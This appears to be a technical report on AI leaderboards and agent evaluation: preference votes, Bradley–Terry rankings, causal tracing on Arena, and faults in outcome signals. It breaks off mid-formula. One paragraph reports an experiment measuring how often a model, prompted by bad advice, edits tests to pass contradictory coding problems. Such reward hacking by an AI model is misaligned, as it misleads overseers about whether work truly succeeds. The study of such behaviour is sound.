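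In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena calls its verification "very pedantic" and explains that it did not set w at 100% because most people would take a helpful answer that is 90% true over a nearly empty one that is entirely true, unless the stakes were extremely high. A legal research team might reasonably want a weight above 25%, especially since law and government had the least accurate answers of any field, but readers could not change the weight when Arena published the explanation in July 2026. The checkers may also have biases. In a separate study, Arena found that language models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. Checking claims against web sources leaves less room for such favouritism, though it may not remove it.

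Voters may reward accuracy even if the correlation between models is weak. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) examined individual answers from 128,317 English-language Arena battles from the summers of 2024 and 2025. They had a language model, GLM 5.2, score every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy, length, formatting and model identity each affected the vote.

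Accuracy mattered more than any other feature, but most of its effect came from bad answers. With other features equal, an average user picks an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 73% of the time, but a perfect 10 over a 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. So voters usually reject a plainly wrong answer, but a few errors in an otherwise good answer hurt its chances less than being short does. This may help explain the weak correlation in Arena's factual ranking. Among the 20 models with the most answers, average accuracy ranged only from 6.5 to 8.8, and differences between models accounted for just 9% of the variation in accuracy. The rest was between answers from the same model.

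Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, but this figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccuracy. Without that assumption, an estimate in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the votes equally well. Such a preference seems less plausible than some error in the accuracy scores. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GLM 5.2 on about 81% of answers when the researchers grouped the scores into low, middle and high. Random errors in the scores would make voters look less sensitive to accuracy than they are, so the true effect of accuracy may be larger. The models in the data are also old, and people may judge the better answers of current models differently.

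Search Arena is the part of the site where models can search the web. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes there in seven weeks. To check whether users were voting at random, they had three expert annotators judge 100 of the same comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, while chance alone would give 50%. The rate would be the same if users and experts shared a view on 36% of the votes and agreed only by chance on the rest. With so few votes, the margin of error is at least nine percentage points either way.

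The check rules out random voting, but 68% is too low to treat a single vote as a finding about correctness. It also doesn't prove the users wrong when they differed from the experts. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the winning answer as the correct one, and they point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted. Collecting more votes would average out random disagreements but wouldn't remove a mistake that many voters share.

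Voters seem to reward citations even when they are irrelevant to the claims they accompany. In about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant, then added the counts to the Bradley–Terry fit. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, or about 50 and 47 points on Arena's scale per unit of the normalised difference in counts. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. Users apparently gave answers credit for having sources without opening them. More thorough answers could contain more citations of every kind, which may explain part of the association, but even then voters were not penalising the irrelevant ones.

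Preference votes are a reasonable guide for some of the work a team wants an assistant to do. In 24% of Arena's text battles, neither answer contained a checkable claim, and only 19% of Search Arena's prompts were simple requests for a fact. People mostly wanted analysis, recommendations, explanations or creative writing, where there is often no answer key and the user's opinion is the best available evidence. But when the team needs to know whether a library supports a certain function or a supplier holds a certificate, votes are a poor substitute for checking the facts.

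### Contests between similar models

Bradley–Terry ranking assumes that a single score per model can predict how often it beats any other, including its own predecessor. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that this kind of assumption can fail for near-copies. His example was two recordings of the same piece of music. Listeners compare them on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins consistently, while a choice between either recording and a different kind of music is a matter of taste. Suppose a company releases a new version of model B that gives the same answers with fewer slips. Voters comparing the two versions will tend to choose the new one whenever they notice a difference. Against models A and C, whose answers differ in many other ways, the slips matter less, so the new version's win rate is barely higher than the old one's.

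Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested for this in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier k to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's score − B's score).

Ordinary Bradley–Terry has k = 1 for every pair. The researchers fixed k at 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models. The estimates were 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

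In Meta's Llama 3 family, the 70B model won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller 8B model. Their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%. On Arena's scale, the direct votes imply a gap of about 105 points, compared with about 73 from the indirect evidence.

The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for the mix of prompts and when they scored each model separately for every week. A smaller set of newer votes, from 2025, showed the same pattern with less certainty. The way ties are counted affects the result more. Related models tie more often (44% of the time for versions of one model, against 35% for unrelated pairs), and counting each tie as half a win lowered the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19.

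Contests between models whose answers had similar wording and formatting tended to be more decisive, as Debreu's argument would suggest. But voters may simply differ in how much they value traits that a whole family of models shares, which would make the family's contests with outsiders less decisive without affecting the contests within it. The votes fit both explanations, so the cause is unclear.

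A correction is easy to add but changes the overall ranking little. In the main data, about 89% of votes were between unrelated models, and the correction moved scores by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most. It predicted held-out votes slightly better than plain Bradley–Terry, mostly because it predicted ties better. When Bakshi and colleagues applied it unchanged to newer models, they could not show that it improved the predicted win rates.

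The failure matters most to someone deciding whether to upgrade to the next version of a model. The leaderboard gap tends to understate how often people prefer the better version, and more votes against other opponents won't fix that. In simulations, the win rate estimated from such indirect votes was off by 2.5 percentage points on average, however many votes there were. About 260 direct votes between the two versions reduced the typical error to 3 points, and more direct votes would reduce it further.

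### Voters who disagree

Even a perfect record of how often each model beats every other model may not show which voters prefer which models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two invented populations choosing among six models, A to F.

In the first population, 60% of people rank the models ABCDEF and the other 40% rank them in reverse, FEDCBA. In any pairing, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes.

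The second population has ten groups of equal size, with these rankings:

ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB.

Here too, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pairing by 60 to 40. For example, A comes before B in six of the ten rankings. F is fourth in every ranking, and each other model ranks in the top three in six of the ten, so each beats F by 60 to 40.

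The pairwise results are identical, so both populations give the same Bradley–Terry fit. It ranks the models from A to F, with neighbours about 23 points apart. If everyone tries the top three and keeps the one they like best, 40% of people in the first population have to choose among their three least favourite models. In the second population, everyone finds their favourite of all six, which is A for 50%, B for 30% and C for 20%.

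Haghtalab and colleagues use a standard from the theory of committee elections to describe what went wrong. The top k models on a list are "locally stable" if no more than 1/k of users prefer any single model outside the top k to every model in it. With k = 3 the limit is one third, and 40% of people in the first population prefer F to A, B and C, so the list fails. A list that began with A and F would give everyone in that population their favourite within two places, but in the second population it would promote a model that is nobody's favourite.

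The pairwise totals are the same, so no formula can use them to choose between these lists. A site would need to know which votes came from the same person. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose an alternative that asks each user for several comparisons, roughly in proportion to k. It builds the list in rounds, choosing models in each round for the users whom the earlier choices serve badly.

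Their proof guarantees that the share of users who prefer some excluded model to all k chosen ones will be at most about 16/k. This is useful mainly for very long lists. For 16 models or fewer, it guarantees nothing, since the limit is 100% or more. The evidence for the method at the top of a leaderboard comes from simulation. Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters choosing among Arena's top 20 models. They grouped the voters into 20 clusters, one for each of the largest prompt categories, and centred each cluster's tastes on that category's Bradley–Terry ranking. The overall Bradley–Terry list failed the standard for the top four and the top five when voters stayed close to their cluster's ranking, but passed everywhere when voters varied widely within clusters. The proposed lists passed in every case.

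So a Bradley–Terry ranking can fail a large minority, but whether Arena's does depends on how sharply its voters' preferences differ. The simulation assumes that voters' tastes form clusters, and Arena's data don't show how tight such clusters are. The method also assumes that a person who prefers A to B does so every time. It must choose each person's next comparison based on their earlier ones, so nobody can apply it to the votes Arena has already collected.

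Other evidence also suggests that people want different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imagined AI assistant. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value appeared in as many as a quarter. People who wanted truth disagreed about what it meant. Some asked for sourced claims, others for expert opinion, and a few for unpopular views. These are stated wishes, and people may vote differently, but Fradkin and colleagues found disagreement in the votes too. A voter with average tastes picks an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the answer without the table. About 46% dislike emoji. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, so most voters favour longer ones, though to different degrees. The researchers treated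 each vote separately, so some of this variation may come from individuals who want different things on different occasions.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo, and they concluded that the overall ranking fails most users. Much of the disagreement between individual and overall rankings may be noise. Users had submitted about 59 prompts each, and there were 20 models, so a typical model appeared about six times in a user's record. With so few battles, luck would scramble a user's ranking even if their tastes were perfectly average. Differences in taste also can't explain why the same votes yield 0.04 by one method and 0.43 by the other. Their case would be stronger if simulated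 users with average tastes matched the overall ranking much more closely on the same number of votes.

One response to disagreement is to publish more than one ranking, as Arena already does by occupation and type of prompt. The prototype in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) lets users select kinds of prompt, weight them and see how the ranking changes. Our team could give most of the weight to programming and the rest to research. This works when people know what distinguishes their needs, but it helps less when people do the same work and have different tastes.

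Ranking models separately for each person would account for differences in taste, but the gain would probably be modest. Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to predict how simulated users would vote under different arrangements. Their baseline gave everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single choice among ten models for the average user. Giving each user the one model that best suited their tastes changed the model for 53% of users, but the new answers beat the baseline only 55% of the time. When the system had to learn those tastes from 40 earlier votes, the win rate was 53%. Generating answers from all ten models for every request and picking the best one for that user and prompt raised the win rate to 65%.

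Keeping Gemini 2.5 Pro and describing the user's preferences in the prompt did at least as well, with a predicted win rate of 68% on a sample of 100 prompts. These results are predictions from a model of past votes, and users' preferences about links alone accounted for 42% of the gain from the added instructions. Still, a team whose engineers disagree about length and formatting should probably try written instructions before collecting enough votes to rank the models for each engineer.

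## Measuring a model's effect on live agent tasks

The team wants to know which model gets the payment test fixed when an engineer works with it for an hour, as well as which model its engineers prefer. Arena uses its live sessions to estimate a model's effect on outcomes like this, with a method it calls causal tracing.

### From a session to a score

When someone types a request in Agent Mode, Arena's software selects an orchestrator at random, and the person works with the same agent for as long as they like. In *Closing Keynote*, Arena's chief technology officer, Wei-Lin Chiang (2026), demonstrated this with a request for a slide deck on Google's quarterly results. The agent searched the web for the report, wrote Python code to build the deck and returned a PowerPoint file. After every turn, the site displays a question about whether the task succeeded.

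Arena then computes its signals from the trace. Model A's treatment effect on a signal is the average outcome of the sessions assigned to A minus the average under the baseline. A's net improvement is the plain average of its effects on the four current signals. If those effects were +12, +8, +4 and 0 points, its net improvement would be +6 points.

These effects include how the model's behaviour changes what the user does. At launch, Arena found that 45% of opening messages handed over a whole deliverable and another 14% let the agent run autonomously. After the first reply, half of the users took back some control, while 22% handed over more. A muddled first reply may therefore lead the user to supervise the model more closely, which may save the task, and the experiment counts that success as the model's. That suits a team whose engineers will supervise the agent, but it could mislead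 a company that wants to leave one running overnight.

Arena randomly assigns a model to each session rather than to each task. In August 2026 Arena reported that users have longer sessions with some models than with others, so the model affects the number of tasks. Suppose A and B both complete 80% of first tasks and 60% of second tasks, but all users assigned A continue to a second task and only half of those assigned B do. Counting all tasks equally, A completes 70% and B 73%. B looks better because fewer users gave it a second, harder task. Averaging within each session first doesn't help, since it gives 70% and 75%. Comparing only first tasks would give 80% for both. Arena uses a similar cut-off, at three tasks, when it measures cost.

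### The estimator

Arena wrote its method for an agent with K components, such as the orchestrator, the tools and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come with every request). Session i receives a configuration

Tᵢ = (Tᵢ₁, …, TᵢK),

with one entry for each component. The software draws the components independently, and pᵢₖ(t) is the probability that session i gets option t for component k. The session then has an outcome Yᵢ on some signal.

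The baseline is a second set of probabilities, qₖ(t), usually equal for all options, which together make up a distribution Q. Let Yᵢ(k→t) be the potential outcome, meaning the outcome session i would have if component k were set to t. The treatment effect of option t is

τ(k→t) = E_Q[Yᵢ(k→t) − Yᵢ],

where E_Q is the average over sessions whose configurations come from the baseline.

Because the draw doesn't depend on the person, the task or the other components, the sessions that drew t are a random sample of all sessions, and the effect becomes

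τ(k→t) = E_Q[Yᵢ | Tᵢₖ = t] − E_Q[Yᵢ].

A site can estimate both terms from its records.

The step from potential to observed outcomes would fail if the assignment of one component depended on another. If A's sessions got the better search tool more often than B's, A's average would include part of the tool's benefit. Sessions must also not affect each other. An engineer who is assigned a weak model on Monday might abandon a half-finished repair and bring the files to a new session on Tuesday. The second model would then get a task that the first had made easier or harder.

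In practice a site may not draw models with the baseline probabilities. It might, for instance, favour a newcomer that has few sessions. Arena corrects for this by giving each session the weight

wᵢ = the product, over the K components, of qₖ(Tᵢₖ) / pᵢₖ(Tᵢₖ),

and estimates the effect as

τ̂(k→t) = (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over sessions that drew t) − (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over all sessions).

Suppose the site draws model A in 600 of 1,000 sessions and models B and C in 200 each, and the models complete 60%, 50% and 40% of their tasks, respectively. The plain average is 54%, because A counts three times as much as B or C. With a uniform baseline, each session with A has a weight of (1/3)/0.6, or 0.56, and each session with B or C has a weight of (1/3)/0.2, or 1.67. The models then contribute equally, so the average is 50% and A's effect is +10 points instead of +6.

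The weights also matter within one model's record if its selection probability changes. Suppose A gets 60% of 1,000 sessions in an easy week and completes 70% of its tasks, then gets 20% of 1,000 sessions in a hard week and completes 50%. Its plain average is 65%, but its weighted average is 60% because the weights count the two weeks equally.

Statisticians call this estimator self-normalised because it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions. A random sample rarely contains exactly the expected share of each model, so the weights rarely add up to the expected total. Dividing by their actual sum makes each term a weighted average, which can't exceed 100% when outcomes are successes and failures. This introduces a small bias that shrinks toward zero as the number of sessions grows.

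With many sessions, the estimate varies around the true effect approximately according to a normal distribution. Arena therefore publishes the interval

τ̂ ± 1.96 × (estimated standard error)

as its 95% confidence interval. An effect of +10 points with a standard error of 1.5 would have an interval from about +7 to +13.

Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, to account for changes such as the arrival of new models. It did not give the rate of decay in its launch post. With a half-life of 30 days, for example, a session from two months ago would count a quarter as much as one from today. The case for discounting old data is stronger here than with Elo, because the tasks, the harness and the rival models in an average all change, even if the model being measured doesn't. Discounting old sessions leaves less data to average, so the intervals widen.

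Weighting cannot correct for the period before a model joined, because the model had no chance of being selected then. Its average covers only sessions since it joined, while the average it is compared with also includes older ones. If users had moved to harder tasks over time, the new model would look worse than it is. Time decay reduces this mismatch, and comparing each model only with sessions from the same days would remove it.

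### A baseline that moves

A uniform baseline makes each score easy to interpret, since a positive score means better than the average model. It also makes each score depend on the other models being compared. The table below adds model D to A, B and C, whose completion rates stay the same.

| Model | Tasks completed | Score before D joins | Score after D joins | Score anchored to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
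| A | 60% | +10 | +5 | +10 |
| B | 50% | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| C | 40% | −10 | −15 | −10 |
| D | 70% | – | +15 | +20 |

Adding D raises the field's average from 50% to 55%, so the other three lose five points each. Adding a weak model would raise their scores instead. The baseline counts every entry once, including multiple versions of the same model, so a company that entered several small, cheap versions would raise everyone else's scores. Grok 4.3 scored so poorly at launch that removing it from a uniform average of the eighteen listed models would have lowered the other seventeen scores by about a point and a half each.

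A leads B by ten points in every column, so a team choosing between two models should look at the difference between their scores.

The last column shows one way to anchor the scores. A, B and C remain the baseline when D arrives, so their scores don't change. Since 18 November 2026, Arena has anchored both its index and its individual signal scores. In the announcement reproduced by Releasebot, Arena named neither the anchor models nor the formula. Arena updated its guide to Agent Mode the same day but left in an explanation that a strong newcomer lowers other models' scores, which describes the earlier arrangement.

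Anchored scores can still change for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose users bring harder tasks, and the completion rates of A, B and C fall to 50%, 35% and 20%. Their average is now 35%, so A's anchored score rises from +10 to +15, even though A hasn't changed and completes fewer tasks than before. The anchor models also have to stay in service so that new sessions can compare them with new models.

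The scores published before the change show how hard it can be to separate these causes. Arena (2026) listed 49 models on 13 August, up from 18 at launch. Three models have matching names in the two lists.

| Model | Launch, June 2026 | 13 August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 (High) | +10.7 | +7.73 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.1 | +6.89 | −1.2 |
| GPT 5.5 | +7.5 | +6.35 | −1.2 |

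A stronger field would lower all three by the same amount. That could account for a fall of about 1.2 points, but GPT 5.5 (High) lost a further 1.8. Arena's changelog lists no revision of the signals between those dates, so the further loss may be due to chance, different tasks, or changes to the harness or the model. Holding the baseline constant would have prevented only the part of the fall shared by all three.

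### Scale and standings

Agent Arena has grown quickly since the week around its launch, when users submitted 160,480 tasks. It had 1.8 million sessions in total by 13 August and 10.9 million by 18 November, an average of about 650,000 new sessions a week between those dates.

Not all of these sessions are strictly agent work. According to Arena, 41% of sessions in the launch week ran commands and 27% searched the web, but 24% used no tools. At the other extreme, one person spent 162 turns working on the autopilot of a simulated underwater vehicle, and the agent made 494 tool calls. The overall ranking averages over all of these sessions.

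The launch scores ran from +10.7% for GPT 5.5 (High) to −25.1% for Grok 4.3. The top five models were within 3.2 points of one another, while the bottom two were more than ten points apart. The eighteen scores average about −0.4%, though scores measured against a uniform average of the same eighteen models should average almost exactly zero. The pool may have included models that the ranking left out, since Arena credits the autopilot session to an "Anonymous model". Some models' sessions may also have produced more usable feedback, which would give those models more weight in the average.

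Claude Opus 5 (High) led in August with +12.19%. Around late October, Arena showed Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) at +20.35%, GPT-6 Astra (Max) at +15.15% and GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) at +13.72%. The rise in the top score doesn't measure only progress, because Arena had revised two of the signals in the preceding weeks and the field of models had also changed.

Since November, Arena has published scores in points instead of percentages, along with separate indexes for areas such as coding, office work and tool use. On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models on 1,064,228 sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led with 1,487 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) with 1,380 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) with 1,329. The highest-ranked OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Max), was sixth with 1,313.

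These numbers come from treatment effects, not head-to-head votes, so although they look like the Arena scores of the chat rankings, a 107-point lead may not imply the same odds of winning. The lead also depends on which signals go into the index. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) was first with 1,346 points and Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) second with 1,338, so Fable's large lead on the index comes from the other signals.

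The order also depends on the type of task. When Arena first split the ranking into code, chat and work in August, Claude Opus 5 (High) led overall and for work, GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) led for code, and Claude Opus 5 (Max) led for chat. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna ranked more than twenty places lower for chat than for code. Our team wants an assistant for both programming and research, so the code and work rankings would be more useful to us than the overall one.

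Splitting sessions into categories can undo some of the benefit of randomisation if the categories depend on what happened after the model was assigned. Suppose a user asks for a supplier report, one model suggests writing a script to gather the prices, and the user agrees. The session now counts as coding for that model, though it might have counted only as office work under another. This could happen in Arena's data because Arena tags whole traces, and a trace can have several tags. Classifying each session by its opening message would avoid the problem, since the user writes that message before the model acts.

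### Tools, prompts and subagents

Causal tracing could in principle rank other parts of an agent as well as orchestrators. If Arena also randomly chose the system prompt, the search tool or a subagent (a helper model to which the orchestrator delegates work), the same formula would estimate the effect of each. Every session would count towards every comparison. For example, with three models, two prompts and two search tools, 12,000 sessions would provide only about 1,000 for each of the twelve combinations, but about 4,000 for each model and 6,000 for each prompt and each search tool.

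For now, K is 1. Arena promised in its launch post to rank other parts of the harness soon, but its guide of 18 November still describes only a ranking of orchestrators.

Randomising more components would show how far the published effects carry over from Arena's harness to others, provided the analyst looked beyond the averages. Suppose orchestrator A completes 70% of tasks with a short system prompt and 50% with a long one, while orchestrator B completes 55% and 65%. If both prompts are equally likely, A and B each average 60%, even though A with the short prompt performs best. If the baseline used the short prompt nine times in ten, A would lead by 12 points. An orchestrator's score therefore depends on how often the baseline uses each version of the other components.

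There is some evidence that models and harnesses interact in this way. *How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, separated the effects of the two on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. It found that choosing the best harness improved results about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses worked better with some models than with others.

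At the same conference, Vats and Golev reported a smaller effect on success in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Changing the harness altered a model's pass rate by only 0 to 8 percentage points, but altered the number of tokens it used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Three harnesses may vary less than a larger set would, and 50 tasks are too few to measure small differences well. But even a few points could matter to a buyer, because the leading models in a ranking are often about that close. The team should test its two or three favourites in the harness it intends to use.

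### Randomising within a run

Drawing the model once per session can show which model does better, but not at which step the agent needed help. This is a serious limitation for long tasks. Chiang pointed out that an agent may make a hundred tool calls before anyone can tell whether it is succeeding. A team that has chosen its model still has to decide which of those calls a person or a stronger model should check before they run.

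Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University designed an experiment for this decision in *Knowing When to Intervene*. They adapted the micro-randomised trial, a health research design that randomly assigns a treatment to the same person many times. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, their software pauses it and records everything that has happened so far. The software then either sends the call to a reviewer or lets it go straight through, with equal probability. It repeats this for every tool call, and the run has one outcome at the end.

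Let Hₜ be the history up to decision t, including the proposed call, and let π be the rule for later reviews. The effect of a review at that point is

b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h],

where Yₜ(1; π) is the final outcome if a review takes place now and Yₜ(0; π) is the outcome if it doesn't. A review can change everything the agent does next, including how many more calls it makes, so the effect depends on π.

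Consider an agent that serves customers of an online shop and is about to cancel an order. Sawarni and colleagues distinguish three quantities an experimenter might want:

- the effect of reviewing this cancellation if a coin toss still decides all later reviews
- the effect of reviewing this cancellation if no later call gets a review
- the gain from reviewing every cancellation, and nothing else, compared with never reviewing anything

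A review of an agent's action can be worth less when later reviews are possible. If the agent would try the same mistaken cancellation again, a later review might catch it. Each review also changes which decisions come afterwards, so adding up the effects of separate reviews doesn't give the gain from a standing rule.

When later reviews are still assigned at random, the analyst can estimate the effect directly by comparing the final outcomes of similar decisions with and without a review. Predictions of the outcome can make this comparison more precise. Because the probability of each review is known, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

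The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few runs happen to follow the rule being evaluated. If a run has ten tool calls, the chance that the coin never triggers a review is 1 in 1,024, so only about two of 2,280 such runs would show what happens without reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model of how the effect of a review varies with features such as the type of call and earlier failures. Their confidence intervals for these quantities are valid only if that model has the right form.

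They tested the model on τ-bench Retail, a benchmark with simulated shop customers, using GPT-5 nano as the agent and GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer. From 2,280 randomised runs, they estimated the gain from nine rules, each of which selected one group of calls for review. They then ran the agent 456 more times under each rule and measured the gain directly. Both methods gave positive estimates for all nine rules, and the direct estimate was within the model's interval for eight of them. This supports the shortcut well, at least for one small agent and simple rules. A team with many possible rules could compare them using one set of runs instead of running a new trial for each.

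The effects varied by kind of call. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing cancellations and item changes helped, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read information made almost no difference on average, though reviewing those that looked up account details helped. On ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls for time and calculations raised its score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, which builds timestamps, the gain was 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6).

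Some of the findings for individual tools are probably due to chance. Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of calls on ToolSandbox and did not correct the intervals for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews never made a difference, one would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. Sawarni and colleagues recommend using the estimates to choose candidates for a separate trial, which seems right.

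The same design can also measure when bad advice is most likely to make an agent break the rules. In one experiment, Qwen3.5 Flash could submit up to six solutions to each coding problem, and some problems had contradictory tests. After each of the first five failures, it received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The bad advice raised the rate of detected violations by 5.7 percentage points when at least 80% of the tests already passed, but by only 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, when fewer than half passed. The effect also seemed to grow as attempts ran out, from 3.3 points after the first failure to 9.4 after the fifth, but the intervals for those two estimates overlap considerably.

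Sawarni and colleagues used small models and simulated shop customers, so their figures are weak evidence of how much a review would help a leading model with a real engineer. Arena has real users but randomly picks the orchestrator only once per session. It occasionally switches to another model mid-session, but these switches can't substitute for random assignment because they happen at unusually difficult moments. The team could use both designs on its own work, first assigning models to sessions at random until it had chosen one, and then randomising reviews of that model's riskier calls, such as writes to the payment database, to find out which reviews are worth an engineer's time.

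## Choosing outcome signals and finding their faults

Random assignment allows a fair comparison of models on any outcome. An analyst could use it to measure a model's effect on reply length as reliably as its effect on whether the payment test gets fixed. The analyst still has to choose an outcome worth measuring, and Arena's revisions of its own signals in 2026 show how a sensible-looking outcome can favour the wrong model.

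### The five launch signals

Agent Arena began in June 2026 with five signals. Three came from users' reactions and two from how the agent used its tools, including bash, the program that runs its commands.

| Signal at launch | Evidence | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed Success | Approve and disapprove buttons on every turn | The user's final click on the task is an approval |
| Praise vs Complaint | Explicit praise or complaints in the user's messages | Praise outnumbers complaints within the task |
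| Steerability | Corrections, such as telling the agent that it misread a file | The user accepts the fix instead of rejecting it or giving up |
| Bash Recovery | Commands that fail through the model's own mistake | Few further commands before one works, with an extra penalty for giving up |
| Tool Hallucination | The names of the tools the agent calls | No call to a tool that doesn't exist |

Four of the five signals depend on a user clicking, commenting or correcting the agent, or on a command failing, during the session. The model influences all of these events, so although random assignment makes A's sessions comparable with B's, it doesn't do the same for their corrected replies.

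### Signals that ignored good work

Until 30 September 2026, Steerability counted only the replies that followed a correction. Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 tasks, of which 50 are easy, 40 moderate and 10 hard. A's first reply goes wrong only on the hard tasks, while B's goes wrong on the moderate ones too. Each model gets one chance to fix each mistake.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
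| First replies that need no correction | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Accepted fixes on moderate tasks | none needed | 35 of 40 |
| Accepted fixes on hard tasks | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All accepted fixes (the old score) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| All satisfactory replies | 96 of 110 (87%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

The old score puts B 20 points ahead, although A made a fifth as many mistakes and fixed more of the hard ones. B scores higher because many of its mistakes were easy to fix. The bottom row is a simple version of the revised score, which covers every reply that Arena can judge. The revised score also counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single one that the model resolves at once. Arena revised the score because the newest frontier models need fewer corrections, which the old score didn't capture.

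The same mistake occurs elsewhere in research on agents. *What Does a Skill Actually Do* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how researchers evaluate tools and skills, which are reusable procedures that an agent can load. In one study it covers, by Cho and Park, agents did better on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they didn't. But on the tasks with retrieval, they did worse than in matching runs with skills switched off. The agents had chosen when to retrieve, and the two groups of tasks differed substantially in difficulty.

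Bash Recovery covered only sessions in which a command had failed, so it also gave no credit to a model that used the command line flawlessly. It counted any later successful command as a recovery. For example, an agent that failed to start the payment test and then listed the files in a folder counted as having recovered, even though the test still wasn't running.

Arena's rules for detecting failures were also unreliable. Every command returns a number when it ends, and zero conventionally means success. The rules flagged searches that found nothing and tests that correctly detected a bug, which usually return a nonzero number even though the agent has done nothing wrong. The rules also missed some errors in piped commands, where the output of one command feeds the next. A pipe normally returns only the last command's number, which can hide an earlier failure.

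On 12 October Arena renamed the signal Bash Reliability and changed both parts of it, which shifted many models' scores. A language model now examines each command's purpose and result, the cause of any error, and whether the agent fixed it within the same call. The score is now the number of failures per call, so a session without failures counts in the model's favour.

Ranking by failures per call can also mislead. Suppose A repairs the payment code in 10 calls, one of which fails, and B does the same job in 40 calls, two of which fail. B ranks first because its failure rate is 5% and A's is 10%, even though B failed more often. Ranking by failures per task would put A first. An organiser who ranks by failures per call should therefore also publish the number of calls per task.

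The Tool Hallucination signal became less useful as models improved. Arena retired it on 18 November because frontier models now rarely call tools that don't exist, according to the notice that Releasebot reproduces. An undated Arena table covers 52 models on five signals. On the signal that appears to be Tool Hallucination, 42 models were within one point of the baseline. The largest effects on the other four signals ranged from about 20 to 48 points.

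A signal on which almost all models score alike barely affects their order, but it shrinks the gaps in the average. If A leads B by 10 points on four signals and ties on the fifth, its average lead is 8 points. Dropping the fifth signal raises the lead to 10, although neither model has changed. The retired signal could still reveal an unusually bad model. One of the 52 was 17 points from the baseline, and it must have been worse, because the field almost never fails and no model could beat it by 17 points. A team could leave such a signal out of the average but keep it as a check on new models.

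Arena's guide to Agent Mode may give readers outdated definitions. Although Arena updated it on 18 November, the guide still describes Steerability as a measure of the reply after a correction, and it defines Bash Reliability by failed calls in one place and by the number of retries in another. The dated changelog is more reliable because, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it includes every change of method since July 2025. Arena also confirmed in its notice of 18 November that the remaining definitions did not change that day. Anyone comparing scores from before and after the autumn revisions needs the recalculated scores that Arena promised to add to its public datasets.

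Before publishing a ranking, an organiser can catch some of these faults by scoring imaginary models. A model that never makes a mistake should come first, but the original Steerability and Bash Recovery signals would have given it no score. An agent that declines every task would never cause a bash failure or call a tool that doesn't exist, even though it should come last.

### When users stay silent

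In November, Arena renamed its Confirmed Success signal "Task Completion" but still measures it the same way. The signal depends on users clicking a button, and those who click may differ from those who don't.

Suppose models A and B each attempt 1,000 tasks and succeed in 600. Satisfied users respond 10% of the time, so each model gets 60 approvals. Dissatisfied users respond 20% of the time to A but only 10% of the time to B, so A gets 80 disapprovals and B gets 40. The observed success rate is 43% for A (60 out of 140) and 60% for B (60 out of 100).

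The 17-point gap between these equally good models comes entirely from who responded. A's failures may be more irritating, or B's failures may make people close the window without responding, in which case B scores better because it drives its unhappy users away.

If s is the true success rate, and r₁ and r₀ are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

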